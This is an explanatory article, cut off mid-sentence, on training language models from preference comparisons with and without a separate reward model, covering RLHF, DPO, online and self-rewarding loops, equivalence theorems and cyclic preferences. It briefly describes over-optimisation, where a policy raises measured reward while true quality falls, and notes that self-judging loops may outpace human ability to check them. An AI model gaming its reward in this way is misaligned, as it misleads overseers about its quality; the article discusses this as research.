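# Can language models improve themselves from preference signals without a separate reward model?

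## The two kinds of training loop and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. Both steps teach the model to imitate text. To make it give the answers people prefer, developers add a stage based on comparisons, in which a person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

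The standard way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers consistently with the comparisons, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which in some methods the language model makes itself. Whether a model can keep improving this way over many rounds is unsettled, and people who ask this question often mean different things by it.

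### Preference pairs and hidden scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked "Do you know who the South African president is?", Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and recommended checking a current source because political positions change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, but the pair alone doesn't show whether the reason was the name, the caveat or the extra length. A network trained on thousands of such pairs can learn any of these preferences.

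People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. *DxHF* (2025), a paper on interfaces for annotators, describes choosing between two generated texts as the most common way to collect human feedback. Annotators can also rank a longer list, which developers then split into pairs, so four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Judgments can also come from another language model, a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, the behaviour of users, or the model being trained. The term "preference signal" covers all of these sources.

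The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt *x*, the policy π assigns a probability π(*y*|*x*) to every possible answer *y*. Training on preferences shifts probability from some answers to others.

Most methods link comparisons to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each answer has one hidden score *r*, and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

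$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the one the judge prefers. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, and a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

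This assumption is strong because it puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, which rules out people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In its simplest form, it also treats all annotators as a single judge, although they often disagree. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time in a 2022 Anthropic study of RLHF.

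### The loop with a reward model

The usual pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a policy that has already been through fine-tuning on example answers. Written as a loop, it runs like this:

1. Collect pairs. The policy produces two or more answers to each prompt, and annotators choose between them.
2. Fit the scorer. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it so that preferred answers score higher. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice that the annotator made. If the preferred answer already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is larger.
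3. Sample new answers from the current policy.
4. Score them with the reward model. No annotator takes part here, so the scorer can grade any number of answers that no person has seen.
5. Update the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and, in some pipelines, go back to step 1 with the improved policy.

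The penalty in step 5 uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that developers usually make just before this stage. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy now gives some answer 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 from its score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The scorer is accurate only on answers similar to those it was fitted on, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022),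 the paper on InstructGPT, adds the penalty token by token in order to limit over-optimisation, which means further training that raises the measured reward while true quality falls. Not every later recipe keeps it. Among the systems that Wang and colleagues review, OLMo 3 and Magistral do their reinforcement learning without a KL term.

Two algorithms for updating the policy come up often in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an additional network, the value model, to predict the score, and makes tokens more likely when they lead to a better score than predicted. It clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

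*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which removes the value model, a network about the same size as the policy. The paper still used a reward model, which scored 64 sampled answers per question. By Wang and colleagues' count, PPO requires developers to hold four models in memory (policy, reference, reward and value). GRPO reduces that to three, and it removes the reward model only where something else can supply the score, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution.

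Pipelines differ in how often they retrain the reward model. Many train it once and then freeze it. Anthropic's 2022 study retrained both the reward model and the policy about once a week on fresh human feedback. *DeepSeekMath* also tested an iterative version, which retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% of the older data. The current policy then becomes the new reference model. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), each round updates the policy twice and the reward model once.

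### The loop without one

The alternative trains the policy directly on the judgments, without a separate reward model. The current policy samples two or more answers to a prompt, and a judge picks the better one. A loss function then updates the policy's weights on that pair, and the updated policy samples the next answers. The best-known loss is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, with both measured against the reference model.

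DPO in its original form was not a loop, because Rafailov and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs, with one round of collecting and fitting. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, objected that such pairs are collected before training, often from a different model, so the policy learns from comparisons between answers it may no longer give. They proposed the simplest form of the single loop. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, at every training step the current policy produces two answers, a second language model picks one of them, and the DPO loss is used to update the policy. The pairs are then on-policy data, meaning that they come from the current policy.

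The single loop can also be described mathematically. In the reward-model loop, the best policy depends on the scorer, and the scorer's training data depend on the policy, so the full problem has two levels. *SAIL*, a method for online training, reduces these to one level by using the correspondence between rewards and policies that underlies DPO. The mathematics still includes a scorer, but it is expressed through the policy's own probabilities.

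A paper that reports "iterative DPO" may still use a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3 and a recipe called RLHF Workflow both ran several rounds of DPO on pairs labelled by a pretrained reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes this as the usual pattern: the policy generates several answers, a fitted preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on those two. Results from such a pipeline cannot count as evidence that the scorer is unnecessary, because the pipeline uses one to label the pairs even though the DPO update doesn't require it.

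### What "without a separate reward model" can mean

The phrase can make any of three claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The most modest reading of "without a separate reward model" is that the loop contains no trained scorer. In every round, outside judgments come from people, another language model or an answer-checking program, and the policy learns from them directly. Guo and colleagues use this kind of loop. If the outside judge is a language model that was itself trained with RLHF, an earlier reward model still influences the policy indirectly.

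A stronger claim is that the loop has *no outside judge*, because the policy labels its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to grade its own output and used the grades to build DPO pairs, a procedure known as self-rewarding training. People may still write the grading instructions, choose the prompts and supply the data that taught the model to grade.

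The strongest version of the claim is that *no outside signal* enters after the loop starts. That excludes labels, checkers and new prompts from people. Read strictly, it also excludes a researcher who watches a benchmark and stops the run when the scores fall.

In Absolute Zero, a method that Wang and colleagues summarise, one policy invents programming tasks and then solves them, without any human-written training problems. Its reward is highest for tasks that it solves only occasionally, and zero for tasks that it always or never solves. A code executor outside the model runs the programs, rejects invalid tasks and checks the solutions. The result supports the claim that a loop can work without a trained scorer. This is easily confused with the claim that a policy can improve using only its own judgment, for which the result provides little evidence.

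A claim of "self-improvement" can mean more than one thing. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as iterative improvement without continuous human supervision and explicitly allows teacher models, verifiers and reward models inside the loop. By that definition, an automated loop around a frozen reward model counts as self-improvement.

The answers could well differ, because the claims differ in what new information reaches the policy. An outside judge can add information in each round that the policy did not contain. A policy that grades itself can draw only on its generation-verification gap, which is how much better it is at judging answers than at producing good ones. If it has no gap, it has nothing to learn from its own labels. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap as the rise in average quality when the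 model's own scores decide how much weight each of its answers gets. For example, if 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 50% of those it rates highly enough to keep are correct, the gap is ten percentage points.

### Rounds and revisions

"Improve" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the model or to a single answer. In a round of training, the policy samples answers, a judge labels them and the weights change, so any gain applies to every later prompt. In a revision, a model rewrites a draft answer to improve it, but its weights don't change, so any gain is limited to that answer. For example, in Self-Refine, which *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) discusses among methods for use after training, the model comments on its own draft, uses the comments to rewrite it, and can repeat the process.

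An experiment in which the fourth draft beats the first is therefore evidence about revision, but not about whether training on the model's own judgments would improve the first draft. However, developers can use each process to improve the other. They can train a reviser, a model meant to turn a prompt and a draft into a better answer. They can also treat a draft and its revision as a preference pair and train the policy on it, which helps only if the revision is better than the draft.

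### Why the second model matters

The most obvious reason to remove the reward model is to save resources. PPO keeps four models in memory, while DPO keeps two, the policy and the reference. Song and colleagues add that a scorer needs human annotation, which can be prohibitively expensive. The single loop may still require substantial resources, however.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* describes iterative DPO as compute-intensive because each round needs fresh answers and fresh labels. A reward model can be fairly small. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, after larger ones proved unstable and compute-intensive. A reward model like this outputs one number per answer, whereas a large language model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict may well need more compute.

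A deeper problem is that a frozen scorer has to grade a policy that keeps changing. The scorer learned from the old policy's answers, and the new policy's answers become less and less like them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reviews theoretical work showing that, under such a shift, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy far worse than the best available. The natural response is to retrain the scorer, but then the policy generates the scorer's training data and the scorer in turn shapes the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this interaction as a game between the two.

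Retraining also does not reliably restore the scorer. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the scorer was a language model with a grading prompt, which the researchers refreshed with new expert feedback during training. After optimisation, its agreement with the experts was still generally below the starting level. Because this scorer was a prompted judge, the result is also evidence against the idea that removing the trained reward model eliminates drift.

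Yuan and colleagues hoped self-judging would help here, because a policy that is also the judge can improve at both jobs at once, and they reported that theirs did. However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better solutions did not make it better at checking them, although training it to check did improve its solutions.

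The standard for judging responses can also come from different sources. A reward model fitted to human comparisons reflects the preferences of the people who made them, including their errors. When an outside language model is the judge, whoever writes its instructions controls much of the standard; Guo and colleagues showed that changing the prompt changes the feedback. A policy that judges itself uses a standard learned in its earlier training, and that standard can change whenever its weights are updated.

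One argument for self-judging is that human judgment may become too weak to guide very capable models. Yuan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both argue along these lines. But where people can no longer tell which of two answers is better, they will also struggle to tell whether a self-judging loop is still improving.

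## Theory: when the policy can serve as its own reward model

DPO skips the reward model but still defines a reward implicitly. Under the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, each reward function has one best policy, and that policy and the reference model together determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to turn the loss for a reward model into a loss for a policy.

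### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the same objective as the loop with a reward model: average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, the best one for a given prompt has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

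The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and the normaliser *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π as

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\right)$$

The policy has no effect on β log *Z*(*x*). KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π_r.

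Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Best policy | Log of best policy / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The products sum to 2.79, which is *Z*, and dividing each of them by 2.79 gives the best policy. The probability of C rises from 20% to 53%. Always answering C would give an average reward of 2, but the KL penalty of 1.61 would reduce the total to 0.39. The best policy has a lower average reward of 1.35, but its penalty is only 0.32, for a total of 1.03. With β at 0.1, the penalty matters much less, and C gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

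Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the log ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the true reward by 1.03, the logarithm of *Z*, so the log ratios are exactly 1 apart, just as the rewards are. For real text, this constant is very hard to compute because it requires summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), so it cancels.

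The last step is to put the policy being trained, π_θ, in place of the unknown best policy, and to fit it as one would fit a reward model. With *y_w* for the preferred answer and *y_l* for the dispreferred one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

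where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss on each pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, with β at 0.1, the preferred answer leads by 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

The size of each update depends on how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. The update's weight is 0.5 when the two answers have equal implicit rewards, approaches 1 when the rejected answer's reward is much higher, and falls to about 0.05 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

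They also proved that writing the reward this way does not limit which preferences it can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π_ref). So a policy that can represent any distribution can replace any such reward model.

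### When the two routes reach the same policy

A real network cannot represent every distribution, and it has to learn from a finite set of preference pairs. Even so, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under certain conditions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning produces the same policy as training the policy directly on the pairs.

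A network with a given architecture can produce only some functions, whatever its weights, and theorists call that set of functions its class. A policy also defines a class of reward functions, because the sum of its log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer can serve as a reward. The theorems' central assumption is that this class is the same as the separate reward model's. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum at each stage.

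The simplest theorem replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. Its proof starts from the fact that fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so both give the same function. The best-fitting reward *r* is therefore the log-probability that the best-fitting policy assigns to each answer. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy closest to the distribution proportional to e^*r*. Since e^*r* is the best-fitting policy's probability for each answer, reinforcement learning returns that same policy.

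A companion theorem adds back the reference model and shows that two-stage training gives the same policy as DPO. It further assumes realisability, which means that the network can represent the best policy for the DPO loss among all possible policies. Neither theorem requires a large or varied dataset, so the two methods agree even on a handful of lopsided comparisons, although the resulting policy may then be a bad one.

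### What a reward model and self-play can add

Swamy and colleagues also argue from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information the data contain about their source. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is a processed version of those comparisons. Its labels on fresh answers from the policy add training pairs but no new human preferences, so the policy could in principle have extracted the same information from the original comparisons.

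This limits how much any loop with a frozen reward model can improve, however many rounds it runs. But the argument covers only how much information is present, not how easily a learner can use it. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, where filling in more squares makes the puzzle easier even if the original squares already determined the solution. The argument also assumes that the networks start from the same checkpoint and see the same pairs. A reward model trained on extra data, or built from a stronger language model, can add information that the policy lacks.

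The same reasoning applies to a policy that labels its own new answers with its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether such labels could make good use of unannotated prompts, and the form of the loss gives a partial answer. If the implicit reward gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, and that answer wins in 70% of the new labels, the policy already predicts the labels' frequency exactly. The expected DPO update is then zero, as long as the reference model stays the same. If the higher-scoring answer is instead labelled the winner every time, the policy does change, because training widens the existing reward gaps, but the labels add no new evidence about which answers people prefer.

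Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, seems to provide a preference signal without a judge. It trains on pairs of answers much as online DPO does, treating a human-written answer as preferred and the model's own answer to the same prompt as dispreferred. Swamy and colleagues analysed a version with a linear loss instead of the logistic one and proved that its expected update equals that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same human-written answers.

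The two updates differ only in a term that pushes down the policy's own samples, and this term averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1. For example, a policy might choose between two answers, giving one 80% of the time, and have a single weight that favours this common answer. A small increase in the weight raises the log-probability of the common answer at a rate of 0.2 and lowers that of the rare answer at a rate of 0.8. The average over the policy's own samples is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

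The proof requires no assumption about the policy's class, but it covers only the average update in the linear version. In that version, all the learning comes from the human-written examples, and the model's own answers contribute only noise. The logistic loss gives different pairs different weights, so the cancellation may not be exact under that loss.

### When a network cannot represent its target

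The equivalence theorems depend on matching classes and, with a reference model, on realisability. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens without these conditions in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume that one true reward generates the preferences, and they rate each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. For this part of the analysis they also assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so any difference must come from what the networks can represent.

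| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Both routes find the best policy |
| The true reward but not the best policy | Two-stage training finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse, even online |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage training can do worse |
| Neither, with matching classes | Two-stage training and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
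| Neither, with different classes | Either route can win |

The proofs use cases with three possible answers, which are abstract but can be pictured as a long correct answer, a short correct answer and a wrong answer of medium length. Both correct answers have a reward of 12 and the wrong one has 0. The reference model gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, and β is 1. The policy can learn only to favour longer or shorter answers, and only up to a point.

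Two-stage training does well here because the reward model has no such limit and learns the rewards correctly. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy as far as it can go in one direction, since either extreme reduces the share of wrong answers. At the limit for length, the policy gives the long answer 87% of the time, the wrong one 12% and the short one 2%, for a value of about 9.9. DPO stays at the reference model, which has a value of 8. Comparisons between the long answer and the wrong one push it towards longer answers, but comparisons between the short answer and the wrong one push it equally hard towards shorter ones. The two correct answers tie when compared with each other, which also favours staying at the reference model.

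Online DPO gets stuck at the same point. Shi and colleagues proved this even for PILAF, which selects answers to compare in a way meant to bring the DPO loss closer to the true objective. Collecting new comparisons during training therefore doesn't always fix the problem with training directly on preferences.

The result reverses when the reward model is limited instead. If the reward model can score answers only by length, the same opposing comparisons cancel and it gives every answer the same score. Reinforcement learning then only minimizes the KL penalty, so it returns the reference model. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns from the same comparisons that both correct answers beat the wrong one, and it finds the best policy.

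In the case with matching classes, both networks can express only a preference about length, and the long answer's reward rises to 24. Two-stage training and offline DPO both end with about 59% long answers, 28% wrong ones and 13% short ones, for an average reward of about 15.6. Online DPO ends with the earlier split of 87%, 12% and 2%, which now gives an average reward of about 20.3. The results differ because the methods train the policy on different pairs. The offline methods keep comparing the short answer with the wrong one, which pushes the policy towards shorter answers. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so this comparison becomes rare as the policy shifts towards longer answers.

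Online DPO does better in this example because it gets new labels from the true preferences throughout training, not because it removes the reward model. The two-stage method trains its reward model only once, on answers from the reference model. Shi and colleagues don't prove that online DPO would also beat a two-stage loop that kept retraining its reward model on fresh labels.

When the reward and policy classes differ and neither contains its target, a more capable reward model can hurt performance. In one construction, the reward class contains every function the policy can express plus one more. Training selects the extra function because it fits the comparisons better, but it makes the gap between the good and bad answers twice its true size. The policy then moves further from the reference model than it should, and two-stage training performs slightly worse than DPO.

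Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with a perfect reward model and a weakened policy. It did worse with a weakened reward model, whether the policy was full or weakened. The results fit the theory, but the models are small, and the experiment derived every preference from a single score.

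### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

A network may fail to learn a function it can represent if data is limited. Swamy and colleagues found that training a reward model first did better in their experiments, even when they matched the networks and the data. They suggest this is because, for many tasks, the reward function is simpler than the policy that maximises it, and training may find simple functions from fewer examples. On this view, the reward model adds no information but helps by narrowing the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. They proved that, if the networks can represent the relevant optima, training in two stages gives the same result as searching that narrower set directly.

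DPO also learns a reward, the implicit one, but it does so through a policy that writes one token at a time, so each token choice has to reflect how good the finished answer is likely to be. Suppose the reward is 1 if an answer ends correctly and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. After one opening word the reference model ends correctly 90% of the time, and after another only 10% of the time. The reward model's score doesn't need to depend on the opening word. The best policy, however, has to value the two openings at 0.93 and 0.16, which are the logarithms of the average e^reward over the reference model's continuations. With a thousand possible openings, the policy has to learn a thousand such values, while the rule for the reward stays the same.

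Shi and colleagues proved a version of this idea for answers two tokens long. They describe each token by *d* features, of which only *k* affect the part of the reward that the learner has to estimate. With *n* comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall to about *k* log *d*/*n*, while DPO's error is at least of order *d*/*n*. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the second expression is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants the theory doesn't specify. The assumption that few features matter has some support in work they cite, where a reward model built on frozen features needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of them.

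However, the proven advantage is limited. Achieving the smaller error requires searching for the best set of at most *k* features, which quickly becomes impractical. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method whose error is at most about √(*k* log *d*/*n*). This bound is smaller than *d*/*n* only when *n* is below roughly *d*²/(*k* log *d*), but the lower limit on DPO's error applies only once *n* reaches about *d*². The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method. The proof also gives the learner the correct weights for the second token and doesn't extend directly to longer answers. When a model assigns probabilities to whole answers through a simple linear formula, rather than token by token, the two routes need the same number of samples.

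Experimental evidence supports the broader claim. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, both as a reward model and with DPO. The separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did when there were few pairs.

### Assumptions that real training violates

No large training run satisfies all the conditions of the equivalence theorems. The theorems assume a Bradley-Terry reward, which Swamy and colleagues themselves call unreasonable for data pooled from many annotators. They assume exact optimisation, but developers often make only one or a few passes through the preference pairs. They also assume that the policy and reward model come from matching classes, but the largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. Even when a policy and a reward model start from the same checkpoint, they can differ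 in what they learn easily, because the reward model outputs a single number after reading the whole answer, while the policy assigns a probability to every token.

The data also differ from what the theory assumes. Shi and colleagues analyze offline training on pairs that the reference model generated, but public preference datasets often contain answers from other models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing this mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers.

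A finite dataset causes a further problem because it often has only one label for each pair. If annotators always preferred one answer in a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards grows, and it never reaches a minimum. The KL penalty does little to stop this, because offline DPO uses it only to derive the loss and never measures how far the policy's own answers have moved from the reference model's. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that, for this reason, offline methods like DPO need preference data that cover more of the possible answers than online RLHF needs. They doubt that this explains the whole difference between online and offline methods, because a difference remained in their experiments although both versions used the same form of penalty.

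## Theory: preferences that no single score can represent

The theorems so far assume that each answer has one hidden score. No set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences, such as when judges compare three answers to the same prompt and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three.

### What a score learns from a cycle

Developers can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons. In the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the other answers and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores predict this, and because the loss is convex, no other gaps between the scores fit as well. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss, while a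 model that stored a separate probability for each pair would reach 0.64.

DPO minimises the same loss using its implicit reward, so it loses the signal too. If the policy can represent any distribution, DPO gives every answer the same implicit reward, which keeps the policy equal to the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. DPO leaves these probabilities unchanged, even though judges would prefer a policy that always answers C over this one 62% of the time.

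Uneven data can make the scores misleading as well as uninformative. If the dataset contains twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either of the other pairs, the best fit scores A 0.13 above C and C 0.13 above B. The model then predicts that A beats C 53% of the time, although C actually beats A 67% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time, the best policy for these scores gives answer A 75% of the time.

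Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model depends on which policy generated its training answers. They propose instead training a preference model, a network that reads two answers and predicts which one a person would choose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this model learns the same probabilities regardless of the mix of answer pairs in its training data. It can also represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

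### How consistent judges produce a cycle

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether individual people have cyclic preferences. A cycle doesn't require any such person, however. Suppose A is the shortest answer, B the most thorough and C the friendliest, and three judges rank them from best to worst:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

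Each judge is consistent, and a score could represent any one judge's preferences. But judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. If a randomly chosen judge labels each pair, the result is the two-in-three cycle above. Preference datasets usually pool labels from many annotators in this way without recording which tastes produced which label.

### A policy that no other policy beats

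Without a score to maximise, training needs a different goal. For two policies π and π′, let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a judge prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. The usual goal in this literature is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent. If two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison, both choosing π\* is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching. Voting theorists call the same thing a minimax winner or von Neumann winner. At least one always exists if policies can mix answers at random, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

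For the cycle, the equilibrium policy chooses each answer with probability 1/3. Against this policy, A is compared with itself, B and C equally often and wins 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3 of those comparisons, which averages to 1/2. The same holds for B and C, so no opponent can win more than half the time. Any uneven policy has an opponent that beats it more than half the time. For example, a policy that always answers A loses to C two times in three.

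If a hidden score does exist, this goal leads to the same policy as maximising the score, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This holds only if the policy can choose any distribution over answers. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three answers have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, and the policy must give the worst answer twice the probability of the best. The highest average score is 0.73, from giving the worst answer two-thirds of the time and the best answer one-third. Always giving the middle answer averages 0.69, but it wins 50.5% of comparisons with that policy.

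The equilibrium also changes smoothly when the judges change. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three types of judge, each of whom has one firm preference (A over B, B over C, or C over A) and chooses at random when comparing any other pair. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model gives B the highest score, and a policy that maximises that score always answers B. If the first type grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, the policy switches to always answering A. The equilibrium moves only slightly, from 35% A, 35% B and 30% C to 32% A, 32% B and 36% C.

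Even at this equilibrium, whichever answer the policy gives in the original cycle, two-thirds of judges would have preferred a particular alternative. A cycle also makes "improvement" ambiguous. A policy can beat its predecessor 67% of the time in every round and still return to its starting point after three rounds, by moving from always answering A to always answering C, then always B, then always A.

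### One round of self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues proved that a single policy can find an equilibrium by playing against itself, which avoids the instability and doubled memory of training two competing policies. This works because the game is symmetric, so two players that start from the same policy and use the same learning rule receive the same updates and stay identical. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several outputs, compares each pair, and uses each output's share of wins as its reward. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models.

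Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a method for language models with the same name, abbreviated SPPO. Both build on a classic rule for playing games, the multiplicative weights update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\right)}{Z_t(x)}$$

Here *P*(*y* ≻ π_t | *x*) is the chance that answer *y* beats a random answer from the current policy, η sets the step size, and *Z_t*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is the closed form behind DPO, with the win rate replacing the reward and the current policy replacing the reference model.

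Take the policy that answers A 80% of the time, and set η to 3.

| Answer | Current probability | Win rate against current policy | Probability × e^(3 × win rate) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.500 | 3.59 | 0.790 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.383 | 0.32 | 0.070 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.617 | 0.64 | 0.140 |

C gains because it beats the common answer A, and B loses because A beats it. The method still gives each answer a single score within the round, but it can handle a cycle because it recalculates the scores whenever the policy changes. Once C becomes common, B's win rate rises, and B gains in turn.

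In practice nobody can list every answer, so SPPO turns the update into a loss. For each prompt the policy samples five answers, a preference model estimates the winner of each pair, and each answer's average gives an estimated win rate. Training then minimises

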